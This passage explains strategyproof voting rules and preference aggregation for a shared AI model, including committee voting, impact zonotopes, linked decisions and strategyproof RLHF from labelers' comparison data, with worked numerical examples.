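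Majority voting belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules. *Voting by Committees under Constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 2005) restates a theorem by Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou about groups that may choose any subset of a list of objects. Here the objects are states, and the group chooses those in which the model answers. If preferences are separable, a deterministic rule that can select every subset is strategyproof if and only if it is *voting by committees*. Under such a rule, each object has its own list of winning coalitions and is selected if the stakeholders who want it form one of them. Adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. The three organisations could thus require unanimity before the model answers security questions and a simple majority for legal ones.

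### Three or more actions in a state

Majority voting does not extend directly to cases where the model can refuse, explain or give full instructions. Le Breton and Sen (1999) prove in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability* that if preferences are strict, separable and sufficiently varied, a strategyproof rule must decide each component of the policy with its own rule. If stakeholders may rank three or more actions in a state in any order and every action can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that the state's rule is a dictatorship.

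The dictator can differ from state to state. For example, the hospital could decide about medicines and the firm about security, so nobody would control the whole policy. The group could instead draw a stakeholder at random to decide in each state, with probabilities that reflect expertise. It could also use a median in states where the actions have an agreed order and every stakeholder's rewards are single-peaked in that order.

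Separability can be relaxed a little, to *tops separability*, which means that changing any one component to its value in the stakeholder's favourite policy always makes the stakeholder better off. Le Breton and Sen show that if a domain contains all tops separable preferences and even one other, only dictatorships are strategyproof.

### When actions change later states

In the earlier two-state model, the AI first either stops or helps. If it helps, it then gives either a general explanation (A) or full instructions (B). Suppose the three organisations have the same normalised returns as before and take a majority vote in each state, with each voting for the action its favourite policy takes there.

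| | First vote | Second vote | Return from help-A | Return from stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | stop | A | 0.7 | 1 |
| University | help | A | 1 | 0 |
| Firm | help | B | 0 | 0.6 |

Help and A win, which is the firm's worst result. If the firm votes for stop instead, stop wins and the firm's return rises to 0.6. The firm wants the model to help only if full instructions follow, so its best vote in the first state depends on the result in the second. Hylland's theorem implies that some such lie exists, because the polytope is a triangle.

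The same difficulty arises whenever some combinations of choices are impossible. We can adapt an example from Barberà and colleagues to a model with two optional features, web search and a long memory, that cannot run together. The four combinations of features are the corners of a square, and ruling out the one with both leaves a triangle. A feature is turned on only if all three voters choose it. The hospital's first choice is both features, followed by search alone, memory alone, and neither. It may vote only for a possible combination, so it votes for search. The other two vote for memory, so neither feature is turned on. If the hospital had also voted for memory, it would have gotten its third choice instead of its last.

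Constraints don't always affect the whole decision. Barberà and his co-authors show that any set of feasible combinations divides in exactly one way into the smallest sections for which choices in one don't restrict choices in another. A strategyproof rule must then also be strategyproof within each section. For a shared model, multi-step conversations about medicines might form one section and single legal questions another, provided that the model's behaviour in one doesn't change how much time it spends on the other. Within a section, constraints quickly rule out almost all rules except dictatorships if the rule must work for all separable preferences. More rules can be strategyproof if preferences are *additive*, meaning that each choice adds a fixed amount of utility, as it does for a stakeholder with rewards in an MDP. How many depends on the exact shape of the feasible set.

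### Impact space

A language model answers far more queries than anybody could vote on, and its designer can't set each answer independently because the same parameters produce all of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a simplified version of this problem in which every query has two possible responses. Each response has k numerical *features*, and αz is the first response's features minus the second's for query z. The vector θₙ describes how much stakeholder n cares about each feature, so the stakeholder's gain from the first response over the second is αz · θₙ, the sum of the products of matching entries.

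The model has its own parameter vector θ and gives the first response with probability σ(αz · θ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This probability is 1/2 when αz · θ is zero and approaches 1 as it grows. The model's *impact* is

ψ(θ) = E[αz (σ(αz · θ) − 1/2)]

where E is the average over the queries the model will meet in use. A stakeholder's welfare, measured as its gain over a model that tosses a coin for every query, is θₙ · ψ(θ). Welfare is a complicated function of the parameters but a linear function of the impact, just as return is linear in the occupancy measure.

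The possible impacts form a *zonotope*, a solid obtained by adding line segments together, one for each query. For example, suppose there are two features, detail and caution, and three equally common queries. The first response is one unit more detailed in query 1, one unit more cautious in query 2, and both in query 3. The three segments add up to a hexagon with corners at (1/3, 1/3), (1/3, 0), (0, −1/3) and the points opposite them. Reversing every answer reverses the impact, so a zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

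Wojtowicz and his co-authors prove that a model can achieve every impact strictly inside the zonotope, and that only one parameter vector achieves each impact, apart from changes that affect no query. A model can only approach the impacts on the boundary, as its parameters grow and its answers to the queries that matter there become nearly certain.

### Why a vote on each query is strategyproof

Their menu test, described earlier, applies to impacts too. If each stakeholder gets its favourite impact from a menu that its own report can't change, a lie can only produce another item from the same menu. Conversely, under a strategyproof rule, the impacts a stakeholder could bring about through its reports form such a menu. The test doesn't produce a list of strategyproof rules, and finding them all is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over finitely many policies. Wojtowicz and his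 co-authors therefore look at families of rules with a simpler structure.

In *issue-by-issue voting*, each stakeholder's vote on query z is +1 if they prefer the first response and −1 if they prefer the second. A function fz turns the votes into a number from −1 to 1, and the rule gives the first response with probability (1 + fz)/2. The function may differ between queries. It must never fall when a vote changes from −1 to +1, and it must equal 1 when every vote is +1 and −1 when every vote is −1.

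Every rule of this kind is strategyproof and unanimous. To prove it, write the welfare of stakeholder n as

½ E[fz(votes) · (αz · θₙ)]

If αz · θₙ is positive, the stakeholder wants fz to be as high as possible, and voting +1 achieves that because fz never falls when the stakeholder's vote rises. If αz · θₙ is negative, voting −1 is best for the same reason. An honest report casts the best vote on every query, so no other report can do better. If all stakeholders have the same preferences, the rule chooses the response they prefer on each query, which produces their shared favourite policy.

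Majority voting sets fz to 1 or −1, depending on which side has more votes. Setting fz to the weighted average of the votes gives a random dictatorship, because drawing a stakeholder for each query has the same expected impact as drawing one for the whole policy. Under idealised conditions, ordinary training on everyone's pooled labels also belongs to this family. All these rules ignore the size of αz · θₙ, so exaggeration has no effect.

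Three stakeholders in the hexagon example illustrate an oddity of majority voting. Their preference vectors for detail and caution are in brackets.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (1, −2) | first | second | second |
| University (−2, 1) | second | first | second |
| Firm (1, 1) | first | first | first |
| Majority | first | first | second |

The majority favours more detail in query 1 and more caution in query 2, but rejects the response with both in query 3. Nobody with linear preferences would make all three choices. Together they have an impact of (0, 0), so each organisation does as well as it would if the response to every query were chosen by coin toss.

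### One parameter vector for the lottery

Choosing one of these three organisations at random, with equal chances, gives the first response with probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and has impact (0, 0). The parameter vector (0, 0) has the same impact, although it gives each response half the time. The group can therefore replace the random draw with one fixed model without changing any stakeholder's expected welfare.

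Wojtowicz and his co-authors prove this in general. The average of the impacts of the stakeholders' ideal policies, weighted by the stakeholders' probabilities, is a point in the zonotope. If that point lies strictly inside, one parameter vector achieves it exactly. If it lies on the boundary, as it does when all stakeholders agree on every query, the group can get as close as it likes by using larger parameters. For example, if there is only one query and stakeholders with three quarters of the probability prefer the first response, the parameters must satisfy αz · θ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, since σ(ln 3) = 0.75. Honesty is best for participants even if they don't know the probabilities.

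Averaging occupancy measures, the earlier method, also reproduced how often the policy takes each action. A single parameter vector may not do so when there are more queries than features. In the example, using a single vector raises the chance of the first response to query 3 from a third to a half. This doesn't matter to the stakeholders if the features capture everything they care about. But if query 3 involves a danger that the features miss, a group would have good reason to check the model's answers to it directly.

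### The shape decides

Wojtowicz and his co-authors find more strategyproof rules than the classical theorems allow, and they attribute this to linear preferences being a smaller domain. Linearity alone can't explain this, because expected utility is also linear, and Hylland's theorem still leaves only random dictatorships on a simplex.

The difference is in the set of policies the group can choose from. Each query with two possible responses adds a line segment to this set, and the group can choose a point on each segment independently. A query with three responses would add a triangle, and a majority vote would no longer settle it. Their model also assumes that the AI's answers don't affect the mix of queries. In a long conversation, the next query depends on the last answer, so a stakeholder may face the firm's problem from the two-state example.

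When preferences are additive, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't imply that taking a majority vote on each comparison makes misreporting worthwhile. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a survey of links between game theory and reinforcement learning, uses the theorem to argue that it does. The theorem requires at least three possible results, and a single comparison has only two. Ten separate comparisons have 1,024 possible combinations of results, but the theorem also requires that stakeholders be able to rank these combinations in any order, which additive preferences don't allow.

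His claim does hold when comparisons depend on one another, which the proof for separate votes doesn't cover. If a group compares three responses to the same prompt in pairs to choose a single winner, a false vote on one pair can change which response wins overall. The hospital did this in the earlier example when it misreported its ranking and turned a Condorcet winner into a cycle. A vote on one comparison can also influence answers to other queries if the group uses the results to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate new responses.

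### What separate votes cost

Voting on each query separately removes the incentive to misreport preferences by ignoring how strong those preferences are. Suppose three stakeholders choose between yes and no in each of three states, and each state matters most to a different stakeholder. A stakeholder gains 3 from a yes in the state that matters most to it, loses 1 from a yes in each other state, and gets 0 from a no in any state.

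| Result | Utility of each stakeholder |
|---|---|
| Majority vote in each state (all no) | 0 |
| Equal random draw | 1/3 |
| Yes in all three states | 1 |

Every state has one vote for yes and two for no, so majority voting produces no everywhere. Under the random draw, each state gets yes a third of the time. All three stakeholders would prefer a policy of yes in every state, because each would gain 3 and lose 2 in total.

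They could reach that result by voting untruthfully. If each also votes yes in the next stakeholder's state, in a circle, every state has two votes for yes. But a stakeholder that breaks the agreement and votes no in its neighbour's state raises its own utility from 1 to 2. Two of them could also make a deal that excludes the third, which would give each partner 2 and the third −2.

A quota of one vote would solve this particular case, because honest voting would then lead to yes in every state. But suppose each stakeholder instead gained 1 from yes in its own state and lost 3 from yes in each other state. The votes would be the same, but yes everywhere would leave each stakeholder with −5. More generally, suppose a rule treats all stakeholders alike and all states alike, and answers yes with probability p when exactly one of the three stakeholders votes for it. Each stakeholder's expected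 payoff is then p in the original case and −5p in the second. The group has to choose p from what it already knows about the stakes, because the votes contain no information about them.

### Unbounded loss and the 1/k guarantee

Random dictatorships also lose welfare because they ignore how strong stakeholders' preferences are. Wojtowicz and his co-authors prove that no random dictatorship can guarantee any positive fraction of the best social welfare when impact has at least two independent dimensions and more than one stakeholder has nonzero welfare weight. This seems to conflict with the earlier guarantee that choosing among k stakeholders with equal probability keeps at least 1/k of the best welfare.

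An example with two queries shows why both results are true. Compared with no, a yes gives the hospital 1.1 more utility on the first query and 0.9 more on the second. It gives the firm 0.9 less on the first and 1.1 less on the second. The hospital therefore prefers yes on both queries and the firm prefers no on both, but total utility is highest with yes on the first and no on the second.

| Way of measuring total welfare | Yes, then no | Equal draw | Share kept by the draw |
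|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over tossing a coin for each query | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Gain over each stakeholder's worst policy | 2.2 | 2.0 | 91% |

The draw falls short by 0.2 in both rows. Wojtowicz and his co-authors measure welfare as in the first row, where a stakeholder's welfare can be negative, so the 1/k guarantee doesn't apply. Changing the draw's probabilities doesn't help in the example, because yes twice and no twice both have a total value of zero.

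The proof uses the same structure for groups of any size. One stakeholder strongly wants something that the others weakly oppose, and the two sides cancel out in the total. All of them also share a slight preference on another matter, which alone determines social welfare. But their favourite policies depend almost entirely on the dispute, so picking one of those policies at random does almost nothing to satisfy the shared preference.

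The loss can't be large when stakeholders have similar preferences. Write θ̄ for the average preference vector, weighted by how much each stakeholder counts in social welfare, and λₙ for the probability of drawing stakeholder n. The loss from a random dictatorship is at most

D · Σₙ λₙ ‖θₙ − θ̄‖

where D is the greatest distance between two possible impacts and ‖θₙ − θ̄‖ is the distance between a stakeholder's preferences and the average. The reason is that a stakeholder's favourite policy is at least as good for that stakeholder as the policy with the highest social welfare. Any loss must therefore come from the difference between its preferences and the average. The bound can be very loose. In the example with two queries, it is twenty times the actual loss.

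### Losses on real choices

Wojtowicz and his co-authors estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices. In one, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In another, 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a food charity, chose between recipients of donations. In the Moral Machine data, people chose whom to save in trolley problems. Community Alignment contains choices between language model responses, and the analysis included 2,387 annotators.

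The *majority margin* below is the difference between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, averaged over all queries. The last column shows how often the fitted linear preferences correctly predicted choices not used in the fitting. For the Moral Machine, that check used a sample of 200 people.

| Data | Welfare lost by an equal random draw | Majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
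|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The losses are relative to the highest possible welfare, measured as a gain over coin tosses, so the extreme case in the proof didn't arise. People in the kidney and food data mostly agreed on which features were good but differed in how much they cared about each. The draw lost more where majorities were narrower, although four datasets are too few to establish a precise relationship. The Moral Machine figure is the least certain, because the estimated preferences predict only 60 per cent of choices, which is a little better than guessing. Errors in the estimates may make people seem to disagree more than they do.

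Assuming that preferences are linear seems a smaller concern. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data. Choosing policies as if preferences were linear would have reduced welfare by at most 4.0 per cent on any dataset, according to the more flexible estimates. The researchers also recalculated the draw's welfare on random subsets of the participants to study how it varied with group size. Their theorem about samples from a larger population covers only the policy with the highest welfare, so it doesn't directly support the figures for the draw.

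The experiments don't include a majority vote on each query, which might have done better. If everyone cares equally about a query, the majority's choice maximises welfare, and a random draw keeps only part of that choice's gain over a coin toss. The share it keeps equals the margin of the vote, so at 80 to 20 it keeps 60 per cent. But a draw gives minorities some influence on every query. When people's choices were nearly deterministic, welfare varied less between individuals under the draw than under the other policies tested, although some Community Alignment annotators still did worse than with coin tosses.

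### Linking many decisions

A group that makes many decisions can learn something about how strongly stakeholders care by limiting how often each one may claim to care strongly. In the three-state example, each stakeholder could mark one vote as strong, making it count as three ordinary votes. If everyone voted honestly, every state would then have three points for yes and two for no, so the group would choose yes in all three.

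In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) developed this idea for many independent copies of the same decision. Each participant must report each type of preference as often as the underlying probability distribution predicts. They prove that the welfare lost because preferences are private becomes negligible as the number of decisions grows.

To see how the limit works in a simplified version, suppose two stakeholders, the hospital and the university, vote on 1,000 queries. For each stakeholder, getting its way on a query is worth either 3 or 1, with equal probability, and each may mark exactly 500 queries as important. If they disagree on a query that only one of them has marked, the stakeholder that marked it wins. If they disagree and both or neither have marked it, they toss a coin.

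Without a limit on marks, each stakeholder would mark every query and a coin toss would settle every disagreement, giving the winning side an average gain of 2. With honest marks, the side that cares more wins whenever intensities differ, and the average rises to 2.5, the highest possible. A mark raises a stakeholder's chance of winning a disagreement by 50 percentage points, whether or not the other side has marked the query, so it is worth 1.5 on a query the stakeholder cares about strongly and 0.5 on one they care about mildly. Because marks are limited, using one on a mild query can mean leaving a strong one unmarked, which discourages dishonest marking without any payments.

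Some false marks are unavoidable because a stakeholder will rarely care strongly about exactly 500 queries. The number typically differs from 500 by about 16, or 1.6 per cent of the total. With 100,000 queries, the typical difference falls to about 0.16 per cent. Jackson and Sonnenschein argue that participants do best by being as truthful as the limit allows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*, found that one bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness was too tight. The theorem still holds with a looser bound, and the fraction of lies still vanishes as the number of decisions grows.

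According to Jackson and Sonnenschein, every equilibrium of these linked decisions gives utilities that approach the intended levels, and coalitions can't manipulate the decisions. The method avoids comparing one stakeholder's utility with another's, because each stakeholder's reports must match a distribution fixed in advance. But the designer has to know that distribution. If the hospital cared strongly about 800 of the 1,000 queries, a limit of 500 would force it to understate its interest in 300 of them.

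The incentive for honesty is also weaker than strategyproofness, because it depends on what stakeholders believe about each other. Suppose the hospital discovers that the university agrees with it on 100 of the queries the hospital has marked. Those marks have no effect, so the hospital can move them to 100 disputed queries it cares about only mildly. Each move raises its chance of gaining 1 by 50 percentage points, so the lie gains it 50 in expectation. Organisations that have shared a model for years and know one another's views on most kinds of request would have many such opportunities.

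## Learning from comparison labels that may be strategic

The rules so far use preferences that stakeholders state directly, as an ideal threshold, a ranking or a list of rewards. Developers of language models usually have to infer preferences from people's choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people called labelers see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these labels to estimate what the labelers value, then trains the model to give responses they would value highly. In this section, each labeler is a stakeholder, such as a hospital whose staff answer on its behalf, and it can lie only through its labels.

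### From choices to rewards

Theoretical work on RLHF usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model* of choice. If labeler i gets reward rᵢ(s, a) from response a to prompt s, it prefers a to another response b with probability

σ(rᵢ(s, a) − rᵢ(s, b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), as before. A labeler that values a at 0.1 more than b picks a 52 per cent of the time, and one that values it at 2 more picks it 88 per cent of the time. Repeated choices therefore reveal how strong a preference is, which a single vote doesn't.

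Rewards are *linear* if rᵢ(s, a) = θᵢ · φ(s, a). Here φ(s, a) lists d features of the response, such as its detail and caution, and θᵢ lists how much the labeler values each. The *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE) of θᵢ is the vector that makes the labeler's labels most probable.

Under this model, even an honest labeler sometimes chooses the response they like less, and may later wish they hadn't. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) therefore define strategyproofness by expected return, before any labels exist. Each labeler picks a reward vector, which may differ from their true one, and their labels then follow the Bradley–Terry model for that vector. A method is strategyproof if picking the true vector maximizes the labeler's expected return, whatever the other labelers do. It is *ε-strategyproof* if picking a false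 vector can raise that return by at most ε.

### Two methods that reward false labels

Two existing methods fail this test even with unlimited labels, which make every estimate exact. *Pessimistic Social Welfare* estimates each labeler's rewards separately and maximises a cautious estimate of their sum. *MaxMin-RLHF* maximises the return of the worst-off labeler.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same lie to both methods. Response a has the features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). The first labeler cares only about the first feature, so its true vector is (1, 0), and the second labeler's is (0, 1). The total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the first method picks a. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting (1, −1), the total for a falls to 0.5 and the method picks b. That labeler's true return then rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

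For MaxMin-RLHF, suppose the second labeler values both features at 1/2. Response a gives each labeler 0.5, while b gives the second labeler only 0.375, so MaxMin-RLHF chooses a. After the same lie, a appears to be worth nothing to the first labeler, so MaxMin-RLHF chooses b.

One labeler who lies can do almost any amount of damage under Pessimistic Social Welfare. In one example, there are eleven labelers, whose reward vectors can have a length of at most 1. Ten of them each value only the first feature, with a weight of 0.1, and the eleventh values only the second, with a weight of 1.

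| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | True total reward | Total if the eleventh lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Response b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

The eleventh labeler pretends to care only about the third feature, which nobody values, and this is just enough to make b win. The labeler gains 0.01, while the other ten lose 0.9999 in total. Reducing the amount of the second feature would bring the group's loss arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

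The lie succeeds in this example because the liar may claim preferences ten times as strong as each other labeler's. If all ten valued the first feature at 1, response a would have a total of about 10 and the lie would fail. Still, a designer who sets the limit on claimed strength high enough for labelers with a lot at stake also lets everyone else claim preferences that strong.

### Why a strategyproof method can lose a factor of k

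Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method for k labelers gets only 1/k of the best possible welfare. Their proof uses a case where learning amounts to voting. There is one prompt, and each possible response has its own feature, so a labeler can assign any reward to any response. Each labeler values their favourite response at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1 and all others at almost 0.

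If the method always picks a single response, it is now a voting rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities.

- **The method has a dictator.** Suppose the dictator ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The method picks a, which is worth about 1 in total, although b is worth almost k.
- **The method can produce at most two results.** With four or more responses, all the labelers might share a first and second choice that the method never picks. Total welfare is then close to zero.

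For methods that use a lottery, the proof gives each labeler a different favourite but the same second choice, which could be any response on a long list. That second choice is worth almost k. Choosing a random labeler's favourite never selects it, and rules confined to a pair of responses must give at least one response on a long list only a tiny probability.

This part of the proof overlooks some rules. For example, a method could draw a labeler at random and toss a coin between that labeler's two favourite responses. This method is strategyproof and would select the shared second choice half of the time. But it would do badly if one labeler had nearly everything at stake, because it would pick that labeler's favourite with a probability of only 1/(2k). For unanimous methods, the limit of 1/k still follows from Hylland's theorem, and choosing the favourite of a labeler drawn with equal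 probability achieves it when no return is negative.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a four-step algorithm that gives up a little strategyproofness and, under further assumptions, does much better than 1/k.

1. Estimate a separate reward vector for each labeler from its n comparisons.
2. Put a confidence region around each estimate, with a radius of about √((d + log(k/δ)) / n). With probability at least 1 − δ, every region contains the vector that its labeler chose. A region is longer in directions that the comparisons hardly tested.
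3. Pick one vector from each region and take their coordinate-wise median, which gives each feature the median of its k values. Doing this for every possible choice of vectors produces a set of medians.
4. For each policy, find its lowest expected return under any median in the set, then adopt the policy for which this figure is highest.

The honesty guarantee also requires assuming that the average feature vectors policies can achieve form a box, so that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. If the reward vectors are known exactly, the algorithm sets each feature to its maximum where the median reward weight is positive and to its minimum where it is negative. With an odd number of labelers, this is a majority vote on each feature. Misstating the sign of a weight can only move that feature away from what the labeler wants, and misstating its size has no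 effect, so the algorithm is exactly strategyproof.

If the set of possible policies does not form a box, people can gain by lying under the median rule even when there is no noise. The earlier choice between stop, help-A and help-B forms a triangle rather than a box if each policy has its own feature.

| Reward | Stop | Help-A | Help-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| University | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
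| Firm | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Median of honest reports | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Median if the hospital reports 0 for help-A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

Help-A has the highest median when everyone is honest. The hospital's lie lowers Help-A's median, so stop wins and the hospital's return rises from 0.7 to 1. If the feasible set were a box, the group would decide separately whether each feature should be high or low. Here it can have only one of the three options, so the hospital gains by lowering the median of an option that competes with stop.

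### Why noise makes exaggeration pay

In practice, the algorithm sees only labels, and a labeler can gain by exaggerating a preference that is too weak for its honest labels to establish. Suppose the average level of one feature can range from −1 to 1. The hospital values the feature at 0.4, the university at −0.1 and the firm at −0.7. The algorithm's estimates from the labels happen to equal these values, each with a margin of error of ±0.2.

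| University's labels | Hospital's range | University's range | Firm's range | Range of the median | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.3 to 0.1 | −0.9 to −0.5 | −0.3 to 0.1 | 0 |
| As if it valued the feature at −0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.7 to −0.3 | −0.9 to −0.5 | −0.7 to −0.3 | −1 |

With honest labels, the median could be positive or negative. Any level other than 0 then risks a negative return, so the algorithm chooses 0. If the university exaggerates, the median is certainly negative, so the algorithm chooses −1. This raises the university's true return from 0 to 0.1.

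The gain is small because exaggerating helps only when preferences are weak. With sixteen times as many labels, the margin of error falls to 0.05 and the honest range for the university becomes −0.15 to −0.05. The algorithm then chooses −1 anyway, so the university gains nothing by exaggerating.

The general proof has the same structure. If the algorithm knew labeler i's true vector, the result would be at least as good for that labeler as anything it could achieve by lying. Using honest labels instead of the true vector costs it only as much as the estimation error allows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is therefore at most

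C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant and κᵢ measures how well the labeler's comparisons cover the features that any policy could produce. With a single feature, κᵢ is the largest average level a policy can reach, divided by the root mean square difference between the responses in each pair. If the level can reach 1 and every pair differs by 1, κᵢ is 1. If only one pair in a hundred differs, κᵢ is 10, and the labeler needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same bound. It can't manipulate κᵢ through its labels, because κᵢ depends only on the pairs it sees.

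This guarantee requires good coverage of every policy, whereas guarantees for offline learning usually require it only for the best policy. The stronger requirement is needed because the other labelers' reports could lead to any policy. If the designer only needs honesty to be nearly best for a labeler when everyone else is honest, coverage of the policy that honest labels produce is enough.

The constant C can also be large. It grows in proportion to 2 + eᴸᴮ + e⁻ᴸᴮ, where B is the largest possible length of a reward vector and L is the largest possible length of a feature vector. This expression is about 5 when LB is 1 and about 150 when LB is 5, and offsetting that increase takes almost 900 times as many labels. Strong preferences are hard to measure because a labeler that nearly always picks the same side reveals little about how strong its preference is.

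### What the median costs here

If all labelers are honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average welfare per labeler falls short of the best possible by at most

C · √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) · κ*

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the policy with the highest welfare, for the labeler whose comparisons cover it worst. The constants may differ from the earlier one. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same bound for labelers that use any weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that never does worse than another, whatever the others report. Such a strategy keeps the sign of every reward but may exaggerate its size.

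The first term comes from using a median in place of the mean and shrinks as the number of labelers grows. Estimation error produces the second term, which grows with the number of labelers unless each one also gives more labels. Ignoring logarithms, ten times as many labelers would cut the first term to about a third but multiply the second by ten. To keep the second term constant, each labeler would have to give a hundred times as many labels. If a developer could collect at most a million labels in total, and the constants and κ* all equalled 1, the bound would be lowest with about 18 labelers giving some 55,000 labels each, which would suit a few organisations better than a large public.

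The factor k seems larger than necessary. The proof sums the errors of all k labelers, but the median on a feature can't move further than the largest single error on that feature. With k identical labelers, the first term disappears, but the bound is still k times the bound for one labeler, even though the group has k times as much data. No RLHF method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than √(d/n) in this setting, so the second term could be improved most by reducing the factor k.

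The first term depends on a more serious assumption. Its proof treats labelers as independent draws from one population without extreme outliers, and assumes that the median and mean of a large sample are close. This is true if opinions on each feature are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose three quarters of labelers value a feature at 1 and a quarter value it at −5. The median is 1 and the mean is −0.5. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the algorithm raises it to 1, for an average return of −0.5, while lowering it to −1 would have given 0.5. The loss stays at 1 per labeler however many labelers there are. Having many labelers therefore doesn't protect a minority with strong preferences, just as a median threshold didn't protect the two organisations that had built their main product on the model.

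If there are enough labels and the best welfare is positive, these assumptions imply that the algorithm's share of the best welfare approaches 1 as the group grows. This doesn't contradict the result that a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best welfare, because the proof of that result uses a simplex instead of a box and worst-case preferences for the labelers.

The results extend to MDPs, where labelers compare whole sequences of states and actions. The bounds keep the same form, but for sequences of H steps, LB in the constant becomes HLB, so the constant can grow extremely fast with H. The box assumption is also harder to meet when actions affect which states come next.

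### Pooled labels as a random labeler

Developers often pool all the labels without tracking which labeler gave which, and fit one set of parameters. A model's impact summarises its effect on everyone's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the pooled model has the same impact as a procedure that draws a labeler for every query and gives the response that labeler would mark.

The reason lies in the point where training stops. Write μz for the share of labels that favour the first response to query z, with αz (the difference in features) and θ (the model's parameters) as before. When the usual training loss reaches its minimum, its slope is zero, which means that

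E[(μz − σ(αz · θ)) αz] = 0

The model gives the first response with probability σ(αz · θ), so its choices and the labels have the same average effect on every feature, although they may differ on individual queries. Each stakeholder's welfare depends only on those averages. The result assumes linear rewards and the same mix of queries in training and in use.

If labelers always mark the response they prefer, without noise, pooled RLHF becomes issue-by-issue voting, with each vote weighted by the labeler's share of the labels on that query. This rule is strategyproof and unanimous. If each labeler's share is the same on every query, it is a random dictatorship.

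Wojtowicz and colleagues add that labelers can manipulate the method when labels are noisy, and the formula shows how. Suppose the hospital and a firm each give half of the labels on a single query. The hospital values the first response at 0.5 more than the second, and the firm values it at 2 less than the second. Each one's return is its gain over choosing a response by coin toss.

| Labels | Chance of the first response | Hospital's return | Firm's return |
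|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 37% | −0.065 | 0.258 |
| Hospital always marks the first | 56% | 0.030 | −0.119 |
| Both always mark their favourite | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The hospital's honest labels favour the first response only 62 per cent of the time, which shows that its preference is weak. If it marks the first response every time, it gets the same influence as someone with a very strong preference. The firm's best reply is to exaggerate in the same way. The result is an equal random dictatorship, and the group loses the information about preference strength that had given it a combined gain of about 0.19.

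Whether perfectly consistent labels count as lying depends on why an honest labeler's choices vary. If they vary because the responses seem almost equally good, consistent labels overstate the labeler's preference. If they vary because its staff read too quickly, consistent labels may only mean that the staff took more care. The labels are the same in both cases, so the designer cannot use them to tell which is true.

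### How the two results fit together

Kleine Buening and colleagues find that labelers can gain by lying under existing RLHF methods, while Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary pooled RLHF can be strategyproof. These findings differ partly because the papers analyse different methods. Pessimistic Social Welfare adds up estimated rewards, so a labeler can affect the result by claiming a stronger preference, whereas pooling noiseless labels counts only which side each labeler takes.

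How the model uses what it has learned also matters. The pooled result applies to a model that gives each response with the probability it learned, whereas the methods that fail choose the policy with the highest estimated return. The two cases differ on the three queries from the hexagon example, even with noiseless labels. The first response is again more detailed in query 1, more cautious in query 2 and both in query 3, but query 2 is now twice as common as each of the others. The hospital values detail and caution at 1 each, so it always prefers the first response. The university and the firm always prefer the second. All three give the same number of labels.

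| Hospital's labels | Learned chance of the first response, by query | Hospital's return if the model samples | Hospital's return if the model always gives the likelier response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 39%, 36%, 27% | −0.208 | −0.625 |
| Marks the second response in query 2 | 54%, 11%, 12% | −0.375 | −0.375 |

If the model samples its responses, the lie leaves the hospital 0.167 worse off. If the model always gives the likelier response, the lie leaves it 0.25 better off, because query 1 flips to the first response and the other queries would have gone against the hospital anyway. The model has only two parameters to fit three queries. The false labels make caution look unpopular, so the parameter for detail has to rise to fit the hospital's labels on query 3. A developer who trains on pooled labels and then optimises hard for the learned reward therefore can't rely on the guarantee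 for pooled RLHF.

### Nonlinear rewards, coalitions and duplicate accounts

Both papers assume linear rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards, restricted sets of policies and other models of choice to future work. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that richer features can represent some nonlinear preferences, but if the features leave out something people care about or training changes the features, the guarantees hold only for the approximation.

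The approximation can take away an honest labeler's influence. Suppose a labeler wants a response to be either detailed or cautious, but not both. They choose the more detailed response when neither is cautious and the less detailed one when both are. If both comparisons are equally common, the best linear estimate gives zero weight to both detail and caution. The labeler would have more influence if they pretended to want detail and dislike caution, because that would push the model towards one of their two favourite combinations.

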